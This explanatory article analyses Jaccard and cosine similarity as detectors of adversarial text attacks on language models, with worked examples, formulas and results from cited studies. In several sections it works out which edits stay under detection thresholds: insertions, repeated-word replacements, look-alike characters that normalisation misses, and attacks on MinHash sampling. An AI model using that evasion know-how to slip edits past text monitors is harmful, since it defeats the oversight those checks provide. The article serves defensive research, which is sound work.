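# Cosine and Jaccard similarity as detectors of adversarial perturbations in text

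## What is an adversarial text, and how would a similarity score flag it?

An adversarial text is text that someone has edited so that a language model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The edit is called the perturbation, and the targeted model is called the victim model. The victim may be a spam filter, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, or a large language model that solves mathematics problems. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studies attacks on models that review scientific papers.

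One family of defences tries to detect edited texts by measuring how much a text differs from its original and flagging it when the difference is large. Two common measures are Jaccard similarity, which compares the vocabularies of two texts, and cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of them.

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, write the attack as x′ = x + Δx, where x is the original text and Δx is the words or characters that the attacker adds, removes or replaces. The attack succeeds if the victim model f's top prediction for x′ differs from its top prediction for x. This condition alone is too loose, because replacing a positive review with a negative one would also change a classifier's prediction, and the new prediction would be correct.

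Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore also require a successful attack to meet four constraints: the edited text should keep the original meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, stay close to the original character by character, and look unmodified to a human reader. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's goal. People who share a pirated PDF, for example, know the file has been altered and don't mind as long as the content survives.

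Their opening example is about as small as an edit can get. A review reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The attack changes "film" to "films". The victim, a version of the language model BERT that they had trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, labels the original negative and the edited version positive. (The printed caption gives the direction the other way round, but a review that tells people to skip the film is plainly negative.)

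### Kinds of edit

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) sorts perturbations by whether they change characters, words or sentences.

Character edits include typos, swapped letters, invisible characters and look-alike symbols from other alphabets. For example, "a summer's day" might become "a 5umm3r's day". A human reader still understands this at once, but the victim model may receive a string of unfamiliar fragments. According to Mosca and colleagues, spell checkers work well against these attacks but poorly against those that replace one correctly spelled word with another.

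Synonym substitution is the standard word-level attack. Mosca and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack changes these phrases to "the tough trash" and "a silly joke", and the classifier's output changes from negative to positive. "Tough" is a poor synonym for "worst", so an attack that a paper describes as meaning-preserving may still change the meaning.

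A paraphrase changes the construction of a whole sentence. "Don't bother with the film, get the Philip Glass soundtrack instead" is a paraphrase of the review above. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that paraphrases a sentence into a given syntactic form.

An attacker can also add text without changing the original. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) classifies both insertion and paraphrase as sentence-level attacks, but they affect similarity scores very differently because an insertion keeps every original word in place. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to a paragraph about the quarterback Peyton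 Manning, which mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model now answered Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published systems, insertions of this kind cut the average F1 score (the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one) from 75% to 36%.

The inserted text does not have to resemble the question. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) took a problem about coin flips and added a remark at the end that cats sleep for most of their lives. DeepSeek V3, a large language model, correctly answered 7/128 without the remark but incorrectly answered 7/32 with it.

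Attackers usually use a program to find such edits. It proposes a change, queries the victim model, and repeats until the output flips or the options run out. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, reports a run of a typo-based attack against an older neural network on 200 film reviews. The network misclassified 43 of them from the start, so the program attacked the other 157 and succeeded on 128. It changed 15.5% of the words on average, or about three words in a typical 19-word review, and needed about 33 queries per review.

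### Tokens, embeddings and the two formulas

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token set of a text is the collection of its distinct tokens, without order or counts. (Some detectors build the set from short character sequences instead.) For two token sets A and B, Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

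J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0, when two sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) applies this measure to word pieces and adds the convention that two empty texts count as identical.

With whole words as tokens, "skip the film" and "skip the films" become the sets {skip, the, film} and {skip, the, films}. They share two of four distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.

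Cosine similarity needs numbers to work on. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a text, usually several hundred of them. Training arranges these lists so that words with related uses end up pointing in similar directions. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one such list. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. If each list is treated as an arrow, the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

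Suppose an encoder with only two dimensions gave "skip the film" the embedding (4, 3) and "skip the films" the embedding (3, 4), values invented for simple arithmetic. The products add up to 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 and each embedding has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, or an angle of about 16 degrees. Adding one letter can therefore halve the Jaccard score while barely changing the cosine. The two scores measure different properties of the text, so 0.5 on one scale is not equivalent to 0.5 on the other.

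### The basic detector

To use either score as a detector, the defender chooses a reference text r, computes its similarity s(x, r) to the incoming text x, and flags x if the similarity is below a threshold t. With t = 0.9, the detector flags the toy pair above when it uses Jaccard similarity but not when it uses cosine.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) gives a less artificial example, in which two altered e-mails have cosine similarities of 0.992 and 0.735 to the original. The same threshold of 0.9 would pass the first and flag the second. In that paper, though, 0.9 is an example of a limit on the simulated attacker, who may only send messages that score above it. Many attack programs impose this kind of similarity constraint on their own output, which should already concern a defender.

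Testing a detector requires a mixture of attacks and harmless texts. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Raising the threshold t increases both rates, because more texts of both kinds then score below it.

Since each threshold gives a different pair of rates, papers often report a single figure that covers all thresholds, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

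A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If 5 of 100 harmless texts look more suspicious than any attack, and every attack looks more suspicious than the other 95, the AUROC is 0.95. Yet a defender who tolerates only one false alarm per hundred harmless texts must set the threshold so strictly that it catches no attacks. *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about software that detects AI-written text, where a false alarm can lead to a student being accused of plagiarism. For this reason, the paper reports true positive rates at fixed false positive rates of 5%, 3% and 1%.

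### Changed text, changed meaning, misled model

When a similarity detector flags a text, the defender might conclude that someone changed it, that the change altered its meaning, or that the change misled the victim model. A change can easily have one of these two effects without the other, or have neither.

Changing "film" to "films" misleads the classifier without changing the advice to the reader. In another example from Morris and colleagues, "winter's" replaces "summer's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" That edit changes the meaning, so a model that then gives a different answer may not be wrong. They also describe a task, sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

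The distinction also affects how one counts successful attacks. Rajeev and colleagues tried their altered mathematics problems on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, and checked by hand the ones that seemed to have produced wrong answers. Only 60% still posed the original problem, and in about 80% of those, the model's answer differed from the solution the researchers worked out themselves. So in roughly half of the apparent successes, the meaning was preserved and the model was wrong. In many of the others, the alteration had changed the problem.

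Morris and colleagues write the attacker's goal as G(F, x_adv), a function of the victim model F and the edited text, and each constraint as C(x, x_adv), a function of the original and the edited text. A similarity score has the form of a constraint because it compares the two texts without using the victim model's output. "Film" and "films" get the same Jaccard score, and the same cosine from a given encoder, whether the classifier is the BERT model that failed or a better one that labels both versions correctly. The score therefore can't show whether a model erred, which requires comparing the model's output with the correct one.

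A similarity score can indicate at most whether a text changed and whether its meaning did. Jaccard similarity responds to changes in vocabulary, while cosine similarity reflects meaning only as well as the encoder represents it, which can be hard to judge from the score. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports an attack on a text-message spam filter in which the edited message had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the original under one widely used sentence encoder. BERTScore, which matches the individual words of two texts by their embeddings, gave the same pair 0.83. The scales differ, so the two scores don't strictly contradict each other, but neither is much help to a defender trying to tell whether the message still means the same thing.

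A similarity score is also hard to use in practice because it needs both x and x′. Researchers who study attacks have both, because their own program turned one into the other, but a deployed spam filter receives only one message. If an attacker edited that message, the filter doesn't have the original, and an unedited message may have no earlier version at all. The defender must therefore obtain some other reference text or work without one. Teja and colleagues compare each incoming text with a cleaned-up copy of itself. The detector in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses no reference text and instead masks words in the incoming text and measures how unstable its embedding becomes.

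## What does Jaccard similarity register when a text is edited?

Suppose for now that the defender has the original text. The Jaccard similarity between the original and an edited copy then depends only on the size of the original token set, how many tokens the edit removed from it and how many it added. The score for any edit can therefore be calculated by hand.

### Replacing, inserting and deleting words

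Let the original have n distinct tokens. To keep things simple, let the tokens be whole words, each of which occurs once.

If an attacker replaces k of these words with k words that are new to the text, the two versions still share n − k words. The union contains all n original words plus the k new ones, so

J = (n − k) / (n + k)

Inserting k new words leaves the n original words in place and enlarges the union to n + k:

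J = n / (n + k)

Deleting k words leaves n − k shared words, and the union is just the original vocabulary:

J = (n − k) / n

If an edit removes *d* of the *n* distinct tokens in a text and adds *a* new ones, the Jaccard similarity between the original and the edited text is (*n* − *d*)/(*n* + *a*). Replacing a token lowers the similarity about twice as much as inserting or deleting one, because it both shrinks the numerator and enlarges the denominator.

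The same edit lowers Jaccard similarity more in a short text than in a long one. Replacing one word out of five gives 4/6, or 0.667, while replacing one out of a hundred gives 99/101, or 0.980. After k replacements in a text of n words, the score falls below a threshold of 0.80 when n − k < 0.8(n + k), which simplifies to k > n/9. The corresponding condition is k > n/4 for insertions and k > n/5 for deletions.

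| Distinct words in the original | Score after one replacement | Score after one insertion | Score after one deletion | Replacements needed to fall below 0.80 | Insertions needed | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.952 | 0.950 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 12 | 26 | 21 |
| 500 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 56 | 126 | 101 |

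A fixed threshold therefore allows more replacements in longer texts. At 0.80, the detector flags every replacement in a text with fewer than nine distinct words, but in a text with 500 distinct words, an attacker can replace 55 of them without being flagged.

The film review from the previous section, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", has nine distinct words, since "the" occurs twice. Changing "film" to "films" gives a Jaccard similarity of 8/10 = 0.80. That equals the threshold, and the detector flags only scores below it, so it passes an edit that reversed the classifier's output. The detector would flag the typo attack in TextAttack's documentation, where three changed words in a review of 19 distinct words give 16/22, or 0.727. The same three changes in a review with 200 distinct words would give 0.970 and pass.

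A text's Jaccard similarity to its original falls to 0.80 when one word in five is deleted, or when one word in nine is replaced. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) uses the score to monitor the instruction files of coding agents and explains the 0.80 threshold as one word in five having changed, which holds for deletions but not for replacements. Madatha also says that insertions push the score below 0.60 once the new words amount to roughly 40% of the original. By the formula, 40% gives 1/1.4 = 0.71, and it takes 67% to reach 0.60.

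Different kinds of edit can produce the same Jaccard score. In a text of 100 distinct words, inserting 25 new words, deleting 20 or replacing 11 with new ones each gives about 0.80. A related measure, containment, can be used to distinguish these edits. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defines the containment of A in B as the number of tokens the two sets share, divided by the number in A. The containment of the original in the edited text is 1 after the insertion, 0.80 after the deletion and 0.89 after the replacement.

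Jaccard similarity can stay high when an attack only adds text. Jia and Liang inserted an eleven-word sentence about Jeff Dean into a paragraph about football. Even if all eleven words were new to a paragraph with 100 distinct words, the Jaccard score would be 100/111, or 0.90. Containment, the share of the original's distinct words that remain in the edited text, would be 1 and so would not reveal the added sentence. A defender would also have to compute containment in the other direction to find that 11 of the 111 distinct words in the edited text are not in the original.

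### Repeated words

Because real texts repeat words, a word that the attacker replaces may also occur elsewhere in the text. It then stays in the token set, and the replacement counts as an insertion. Changing one "the" in the film review to "a" gives a similarity of 9/10 = 0.90.

If the new word is already in the text, a replacement has the same effect on the score as a deletion. Changing "buy" to "skip" turns the review into "Skip the film and skip the philip glass soundtrack cd", which now advises against the film as well as the soundtrack. The edit reverses the advice about the film but lowers the score only to 8/9, or 0.889, a smaller drop than adding an "s" to "film" causes.

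Replacing a word does not change a text's token set if the old word still appears elsewhere in the text and the new word was already there. For example, changing the second "Bob" to "Ann" in "Ann owes Bob and Bob owes Carl" changes who owes Carl, but both sentences have the token set {ann, owes, bob, and, carl}, so their Jaccard similarity is 1.

These cases are more common in longer texts because they already contain most of the everyday words an attacker might use. Also, the n in the formulas counts distinct words, and a 500-word article has far fewer than 500 of them.

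### Word order, word counts and the importance of a word

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same token set and so a Jaccard similarity of 1. An attacker can rearrange an entire text, or repeat any of its words any number of times, without changing the score. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026), a study of copied software, accounts for order by pairing Jaccard similarity with a "fuzzy hash", a short code computed from a file's bytes that stays similar when long stretches of the file survive in their original order.

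Broder restores word counts by labelling each token with its occurrence number, so that the first "rose" in a text and the second become different members of the set. He compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". As plain sets, the two share three of five distinct words and score 60%. With labels, they share seven of ten members and score 70%. The labels would lower the score if an edit repeated a word a thousand times, but they don't record word order. Broder points out that a score of 100% on labelled single words means only that one text is a rearrangement of the other.

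Jaccard similarity also gives every word the same weight. The instruction "You must not open the valve" has six distinct words. Changing "the" to "a" gives a similarity of 5/7, or 0.714. Changing "not" to "now" gives the same score, although it turns a prohibition into an order. Deleting "not" also turns it into an order but gives a higher score of 5/6, or 0.833. A detector that flags scores below 0.80 would therefore flag the change from "the" to "a" and pass the deletion of "not".

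Dropping common words such as "the" before building the sets makes the remaining words count for more. This helps with the change from "the" to "a", which would then score 1. But many standard lists of words to drop include "not", and with those lists, deleting "not" would also score 1.

### Choosing the tokens

The score also depends on the choice of token, which so far has been the whole word. With whole words, the edit from "skip the film" to "skip the films" scores 0.5. A tokenizer that splits "films" into the word pieces "film" and "s" would keep all three original tokens and add one, for a score of 3/4, or 0.75. With sequences of three characters, counting spaces, the original contains eleven distinct sequences, from "ski" to "ilm". The edited version adds only "lms", so the score is 11/12, or about 0.917. Because the same edit scores differently with each kind of token, a threshold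 tuned for one can't be reused for another.

A common compromise is to use overlapping sequences of words, known as shingles. The sentence "you must not open the valve" has four three-word shingles: "you must not", "must not open", "not open the" and "open the valve". A text of 100 words has 98 of them. If all 98 are distinct, replacing a word in the interior destroys the three shingles that contain it and creates three new ones. The score is

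(98 − 3) / (98 + 3) = 95/101 = 0.941

compared with 0.980 for single words. For shingles of w words in a text of n words, with all shingles distinct, one interior replacement gives (n + 1 − 2w)/(n + 1). In a 100-word text, five-word shingles bring the score down to 0.901 and ten-word shingles to 0.802.

With three-word shingles, the location of the changes also matters. Four replacements scattered through the 100-word text destroy twelve shingles and lower the score to 86/110, or 0.782, which is below the 0.80 threshold. With single words, it took twelve replacements to fall below it. If the four replaced words are adjacent, they destroy only six shingles, and the score is 92/104, or 0.885.

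Shingles are hardly any better than single words at detecting appended text. Appending eleven words adds eleven new shingles and removes none, so the score is 98/109, or 0.899, compared with 0.901 for single words. Switching to shingles therefore does little to stop an attacker who appends a remark about cats to a mathematics problem, as Rajeev and colleagues did.

Jaccard similarity registers word order when it compares sets of shingles. With two-word shingles, "dog bites man" becomes {dog bites, bites man} and "man bites dog" becomes {man bites, bites dog}. The sets share nothing, so the score drops from 1 to 0. The effect is milder in longer texts, because moving a passage destroys only the shingles that cross its edges. With three-word shingles, swapping two neighbouring passages in the middle of a 100-word text breaks it at three places and destroys two shingles at each, for a score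 of 0.885.

Long shingles make the score more sensitive to rearrangement, but Broder warns that they can make it too sensitive to small alterations, since each changed token affects w shingles. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman caution in *Mining of Massive Datasets* that very short shingles appear in most documents, which makes unrelated texts look similar. For example, almost any page of English contains most of the common two-letter sequences. Leskovec (2024) reports in *Mining Massive Datasets* that character shingles of length eight to ten are often used in practice.

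The choice of which units to compare affects scores on real text as well as toy examples. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* compares answers a model produced by always taking the most likely next token with answers it produced by random sampling. For one model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.337 with single word pieces, 0.187 with adjacent pairs and 0.269 after the researchers removed common function words. Some of the overlap in the first figure came from words like "the" and "of", which two English texts would share anyway.

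### Misspellings, look-alike characters and normalisation

When the tokens are whole words, Jaccard similarity treats a misspelling as a new word, so changing "terrible" to "terible" lowers the score exactly as much as changing it to "wonderful". Using three-character sequences as tokens distinguishes the two edits, because "terrible" and "terible" share four of their seven distinct sequences, while "terrible" and "wonderful" share none.

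Splitting words into subword tokens can make a misspelling lower Jaccard similarity more than an ordinary word replacement does. If the tokenizer has a single token for the correct spelling but splits the misspelling into three new ones, the edit removes one token and adds three. In a text with 20 distinct tokens, the similarity is then 19/23, or 0.826, compared with 19/21, or 0.905, when one new token replaces another. If the victim model uses the same tokenizer, the score reflects a change in that model's input.

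Before computing the score, a defender usually normalises the texts by converting superficial variants to a standard form. Broder, Glassman and colleagues strip out formatting and capitalisation in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, so that two copies of a web page with different layouts count as the same. This prevents false alarms, but any edit that normalisation undoes will score 1. For example, if normalisation also removes punctuation, "No, refunds are due" and "No refunds are due" become identical.

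Swapping one letter for a look-alike lowers the Jaccard score as much as replacing the whole word, even though the text looks unchanged to a human reader. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same on most screens, but the Unicode standard assigns them different numbers. A word containing the Cyrillic letter therefore counts as a new token.

Unicode's normalisation rules, which reconcile different encodings of the same character, solve only part of the problem. The "é" in "café" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and copying text between programs may change which is used. Without normalisation, this harmless difference lowers the Jaccard score. The normalisation form NFC merges the two encodings, and the broader NFKC also converts variants such as full-width letters to ordinary ones. Neither form converts the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because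 they belong to different alphabets, and neither removes an invisible zero-width space from the middle of a word.

To undo such edits, the defender needs a separate table of look-alikes and a list of characters to delete. Take "Shall I compare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", which has one altered word out of eight and scores 7/9, or 0.778, against the original. A table that turns 5 into "s" and 3 into "e" restores the original spelling and brings the score to 1. (It also garbles any genuine 5 or 3 in the text, such as a price.)

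A score of 1 on normalised text is reassuring only if the victim model also receives the normalised text, because normalisation has then removed the attack. If the model receives the raw text, the attack still reaches it, but the detector's score doesn't show it. A defender who wants to catch look-alikes should therefore compute the score on the raw text as well. A low raw score with a normalised score of 1 suggests that only characters changed, though such a change can be innocent, as with the two encodings of "café".

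### Estimating the score with MinHash

Computing one Jaccard score takes little time, but comparing an incoming text with millions of stored ones takes a lot. MinHash, which Broder developed for finding near-duplicate web pages, replaces each text's set of shingles with a short list of numbers. If all possible shingles are shuffled into a random order, every shingle in the union of two texts' sets, A and B, has the same chance of coming first. The two texts have the same first shingle exactly when the earliest shingle in the union belongs to both. The probability of a match is therefore |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the Jaccard similarity, as Broder (2000) proves in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*. Repeating this with m independent shuffles gives each text a list of m first shingles, which is all the program has to store. The share of positions at which two lists agree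 estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two texts.

Estimating the Jaccard score from random shuffles introduces sampling error. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes the cleaning of a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error as √(J(1 − J)/m), where J is the true score and m is the number of shuffles. With the 64 shuffles used there, the standard error is 0.0625 at a true score of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.80. Replacing one word in a 100-word text lowers the single-word score by only 0.02, so there is a 28% chance (0.980 to the 64th power) that all 64 positions agree and the edited text looks identical to the original. With three-word shingles, the chance falls to 2%.

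Errors of this size change decisions near a threshold. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 112 hash values, which serve as the shuffles, and treats two documents as near-duplicates if their estimated similarity exceeds 0.8. At that setting, a pair whose true score is 0.84 will be missed about one time in eight, and a pair at 0.76 will be wrongly flagged about one time in six. Halving the error takes four times as many values. *Understanding Circulant Permutation to Extend the CMinHash Estimator* (2026) discusses a variant that needs only two independent shuffles and has a lower variance than the original method.

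Another remedy is to use MinHash only to find candidates and then compute their exact scores. *SomaliWeb v1* does this with a threshold of 0.80. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same method to remove repeated samples from a language model's training data, with a threshold of 0.95 between training samples and 0.80 when one of the samples came from an evaluation. The exact computation removes false matches, but it can't recover pairs that MinHash missed. The report also acknowledges that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can have low Jaccard scores even when computed exactly.

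These systems look for high scores, and their designers want small edits to make little difference, whereas a defender against adversarial text wants small edits to stand out. Broder, Glassman and colleagues did suggest a similar use, checking whether someone has made small changes to a document that should stay fixed, such as a licence agreement. But they describe the security of their method as "rather limited", because it always selects its sample of shingles by the same rule. Someone who knows the rule can work out which shingles are in the sample and try to change only the others. They point to an alternative by Nevin Heintze that draws a fresh sample from a larger stored set, which is more secure but needs much more storage.

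## What does cosine similarity between embeddings register?

A defender can compute a cosine without any language model. Give every word its own position in a long list, and represent a text by writing 1 at the positions of the words it contains and 0 everywhere else. For two texts with token sets A and B, the sum of products then counts the shared tokens, and the length of each list is the square root of the size of its set:

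cos = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| |B|)

If both sets have n tokens and share m of them, the cosine is c = m/n and the Jaccard similarity is J = m/(2n − m). Dividing the top and bottom of J by n gives

J = c / (2 − c)

J increases with c, so the two scores rank such pairs identically, and every threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. For example, a Jaccard threshold of 0.80 is equivalent to a cosine threshold of 0.889.

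When the sets differ in size, Jaccard and cosine similarity can rank edits differently, but not by much. In a text of 100 distinct words, replacing 11 words gives a Jaccard score of 0.802 and a cosine of 0.890, while inserting 25 gives 0.800 and 0.894. The replacement therefore scores slightly higher on Jaccard, and the insertion slightly higher on cosine.

In these lists, all words are at right angles to each other, so "film" is as far from "films" as it is from "valve". Cosine similarity adds a new kind of information only when a model has learned the embeddings, because the vectors for related words can then point in similar directions.

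### Averaging word embeddings

The simplest way to embed a whole text is to average the learned embeddings of its n words, which gives a vector e. If an attacker replaces one word with another whose embedding differs from the original's by a vector d, the average becomes e + d/n.

Split d into a part that points along e and a part d⊥ at right angles to it. The part along e changes the length of the average, which cosine ignores. The other part turns the average by an angle θ of about |d⊥| / (n|e|), measured in radians. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, an approximation that Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, uses to relate cosine to distances on a sphere. The drop in cosine is therefore about

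|d⊥|² / (2n²|e|²)

Suppose that d⊥ is as long as e. The cosine drop is then 0.005 in a text of 10 words and 0.00005 in a text of 100, a hundredfold decrease. If all the words are distinct, the Jaccard drop shrinks only about ninefold, from 0.182 to 0.020.

This comparison assumes that |e| stays the same as the text grows, which is reasonable if the word vectors share a common direction. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel in the average, so |e| shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the drop in cosine shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The lists of ones and zeros behave this way, so one replacement among 100 words lowers their cosine by 0.01.

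Several edits lower the cosine more when they push the average in the same direction. With the same lengths as before, ten replacements in a 100-word text lower the cosine by about 0.0005 if their changes point in unrelated directions, and by about 0.005 if they all point the same way. Scattered synonym swaps probably resemble the first case, while edits that shift the text towards another topic resemble the second.

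Like a token set, an average ignores word order, so rearranging a text leaves the cosine at exactly 1.

### Encoders that read words in context

Most current sentence encoders are transformers, neural networks that compute each word's vector from the words around it, so editing one word also changes the vectors of unedited words. When the encoder combines these vectors into one, often by averaging, the changes can add up to far more than d/n, or they can partly cancel.

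Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, measured how much a word's vector changes when earlier text in the same sentence is edited. They used a language model to write sentences around 1,200 chosen English words. With SBERT, a widely used sentence encoder, replacing an earlier word with a synonym turned the chosen word's vector by 11 degrees on average, and adding a negation turned it by 24 degrees. Fixed word embeddings would not change in either case.

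*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the embedding of a whole sentence moves further than averaging would predict. They used SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, to embed a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the sentence with the opposite meaning scored higher.

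For a text of this length, the averaging formula predicts a drop of about 0.00025 for one added word, if d⊥ (the part of the word's vector at right angles to the average, e) is again as long as e. The negation lowered SONAR's score by 0.02, about 80 times as much. Averaging alone would produce a drop that large only if d⊥ were about nine times as long as e.

Yet the cosine gives a defender hardly any more information here than counting words would. The sentence has 40 distinct words, so its Jaccard similarity to the edited version is 40/42, or 0.95, after adding "very well" and 40/41, or 0.98, after adding "not". One hand-picked sentence can't establish how often this happens, and the comparison is uneven because "very well" is two words. But the example does show that a higher cosine doesn't always mean a closer meaning.

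The embeddings may still contain a difference that their cosine similarity does not reflect. SONAR has a decoder that turns embeddings back into text, and Kersting and colleagues used it on points between the embeddings of two restaurant reviews. The decoder produced a sentence about terrible food and slow service at one end and one about excellent cuisine and prompt service at the other, so the embeddings recorded whether the food was good. But cosine similarity adds up the products of all 1,024 pairs of entries, with no extra weight for the ones that distinguish praise from complaint.

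### What training puts into an embedding

Word2Vec, an early method for learning word embeddings, trains a small network to predict the words that occur near a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. "Terrible" and "wonderful" both appear before "film" and "food", so this kind of training can place opposites close together.

Developers usually train sentence encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, use a common version of this method. For a question q and its correct passage p, training tries to reduce

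−log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the correct passage and a set of wrong ones, and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss is small when the question's cosine with the correct passage is well above its cosines with the others. Since most of the wrong passages are about something else, the encoder can usually achieve a small loss by recognising the topic. Negated copies of the correct passage rarely appear among the wrong ones, so training does little to make the encoder separate a passage from its negation.

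Ralev and colleagues then tested how such an encoder handles small edits that change a sentence's meaning. The edits added or removed a negation, changed who did what or which adjective belonged to which noun, or reversed a spatial relation. After ordinary training, the negated and reordered sentences scored close to the range of genuine question–passage pairs, and the sentences with reversed spatial relations scored near the maximum.

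Mahajan and colleagues compared whole sentences as well as single words. The table gives the average angle between an original sentence and its altered version. A smaller angle means a higher cosine. SBERT and SimCSE are sentence encoders. The others are large language models trained to generate text, and their embeddings come from their internal states.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Shuffled words | Paraphrase |
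|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 19.5° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 15.0° | 26.2° |
| LLaMA2 | 12.9° | 16.8° | 22.8° | 51.9° | 26.4° |
| LLaMA3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 38.3° | 27.2° |
| Mistral | 11.2° | 14.9° | 19.7° | 27.9° | 25.9° |
| OLMo | 13.8° | 18.7° | 24.5° | 34.7° | 31.2° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 13.0° | 15.5° | 20.1° |

Every model moved the sentence further for an antonym than for a synonym, and further still for a negation, so none of them ignored meaning. But six of the seven put a paraphrase further from the original than a negated copy, and SimCSE separated the two by less than a degree. Word order had very different effects. LLaMA2 placed shuffled sentences about twice as far away as paraphrases, while SBERT placed them less than half as far. (Some of the shuffling only exchanged one or two words, and all the sentences are synthetic,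 so the exact angles may not carry over to ordinary writing.)

The paraphrases differ from their originals in more words than the negations do, which probably explains much of this. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, separate wording from meaning more carefully. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph, such as swapping the agent and target of an action or negating a verb, and generates a new sentence from it. They kept only results that a separate model confidently classified as contradicting the original. Two human annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of a sample of 200.

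The test compares each original sentence with an altered version and a genuine paraphrase. In one example, the original is "you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", and the altered version has "don't need" in place of "need". In the paraphrase, the advice is to find someone similar to Warren to handle it. An encoder fails if the altered version scores at least as high as the paraphrase.

Li and colleagues ran about 13,000 of these comparisons on 29 encoders. The encoders failed on 31% of the antonym replacements, 29% of the negations and 21% of the role swaps. They failed on only 10% of the edits that removed a detail and 9% of those that replaced a word with a more general one, such as "animal" for "snake".

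The results also depended heavily on how much wording the paraphrases shared with the originals. The average word-overlap score was 0.9 in one of the two source collections and 0.4 in the other. On a measure that combines the share of comparisons won with AUROC, LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, scored 0.97 out of 1 on the first collection and 0.54 on the second. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Encoders therefore differ a lot in how much they depend on shared wording, and a defender who tests one only on paraphrases with similar wording will overestimate its performance.

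### Training an encoder to notice small reversals

An obvious remedy is to include small reversals in the training data. Ralev and colleagues did this with four encoders. In about 19% of the training examples, the encoder had to separate a sentence from slightly altered copies of it. The cosines fell clearly for negations and reversed spatial relations, but less clearly for role swaps and reassigned adjectives.

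The extra training also made the encoders worse at finding relevant documents. A standard measure of how well the top ten results are ranked fell by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40% for GTE-ModernBERT-base, a larger one.

They explain this trade-off with a geometric argument, which they adapt from work on models that match images with captions. Suppose that a phrase made of two parts, x₁ and x₂, has to stay close to each part and far from unrelated material. The best position for its embedding is then roughly the sum of the two parts' embeddings, scaled to length 1:

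e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so this arrangement tends to erase information about which noun an adjective describes and who acted on whom. They conclude that no encoder that groups texts by content in this way can separate all paraphrases from all small reversals by a fixed cosine gap.

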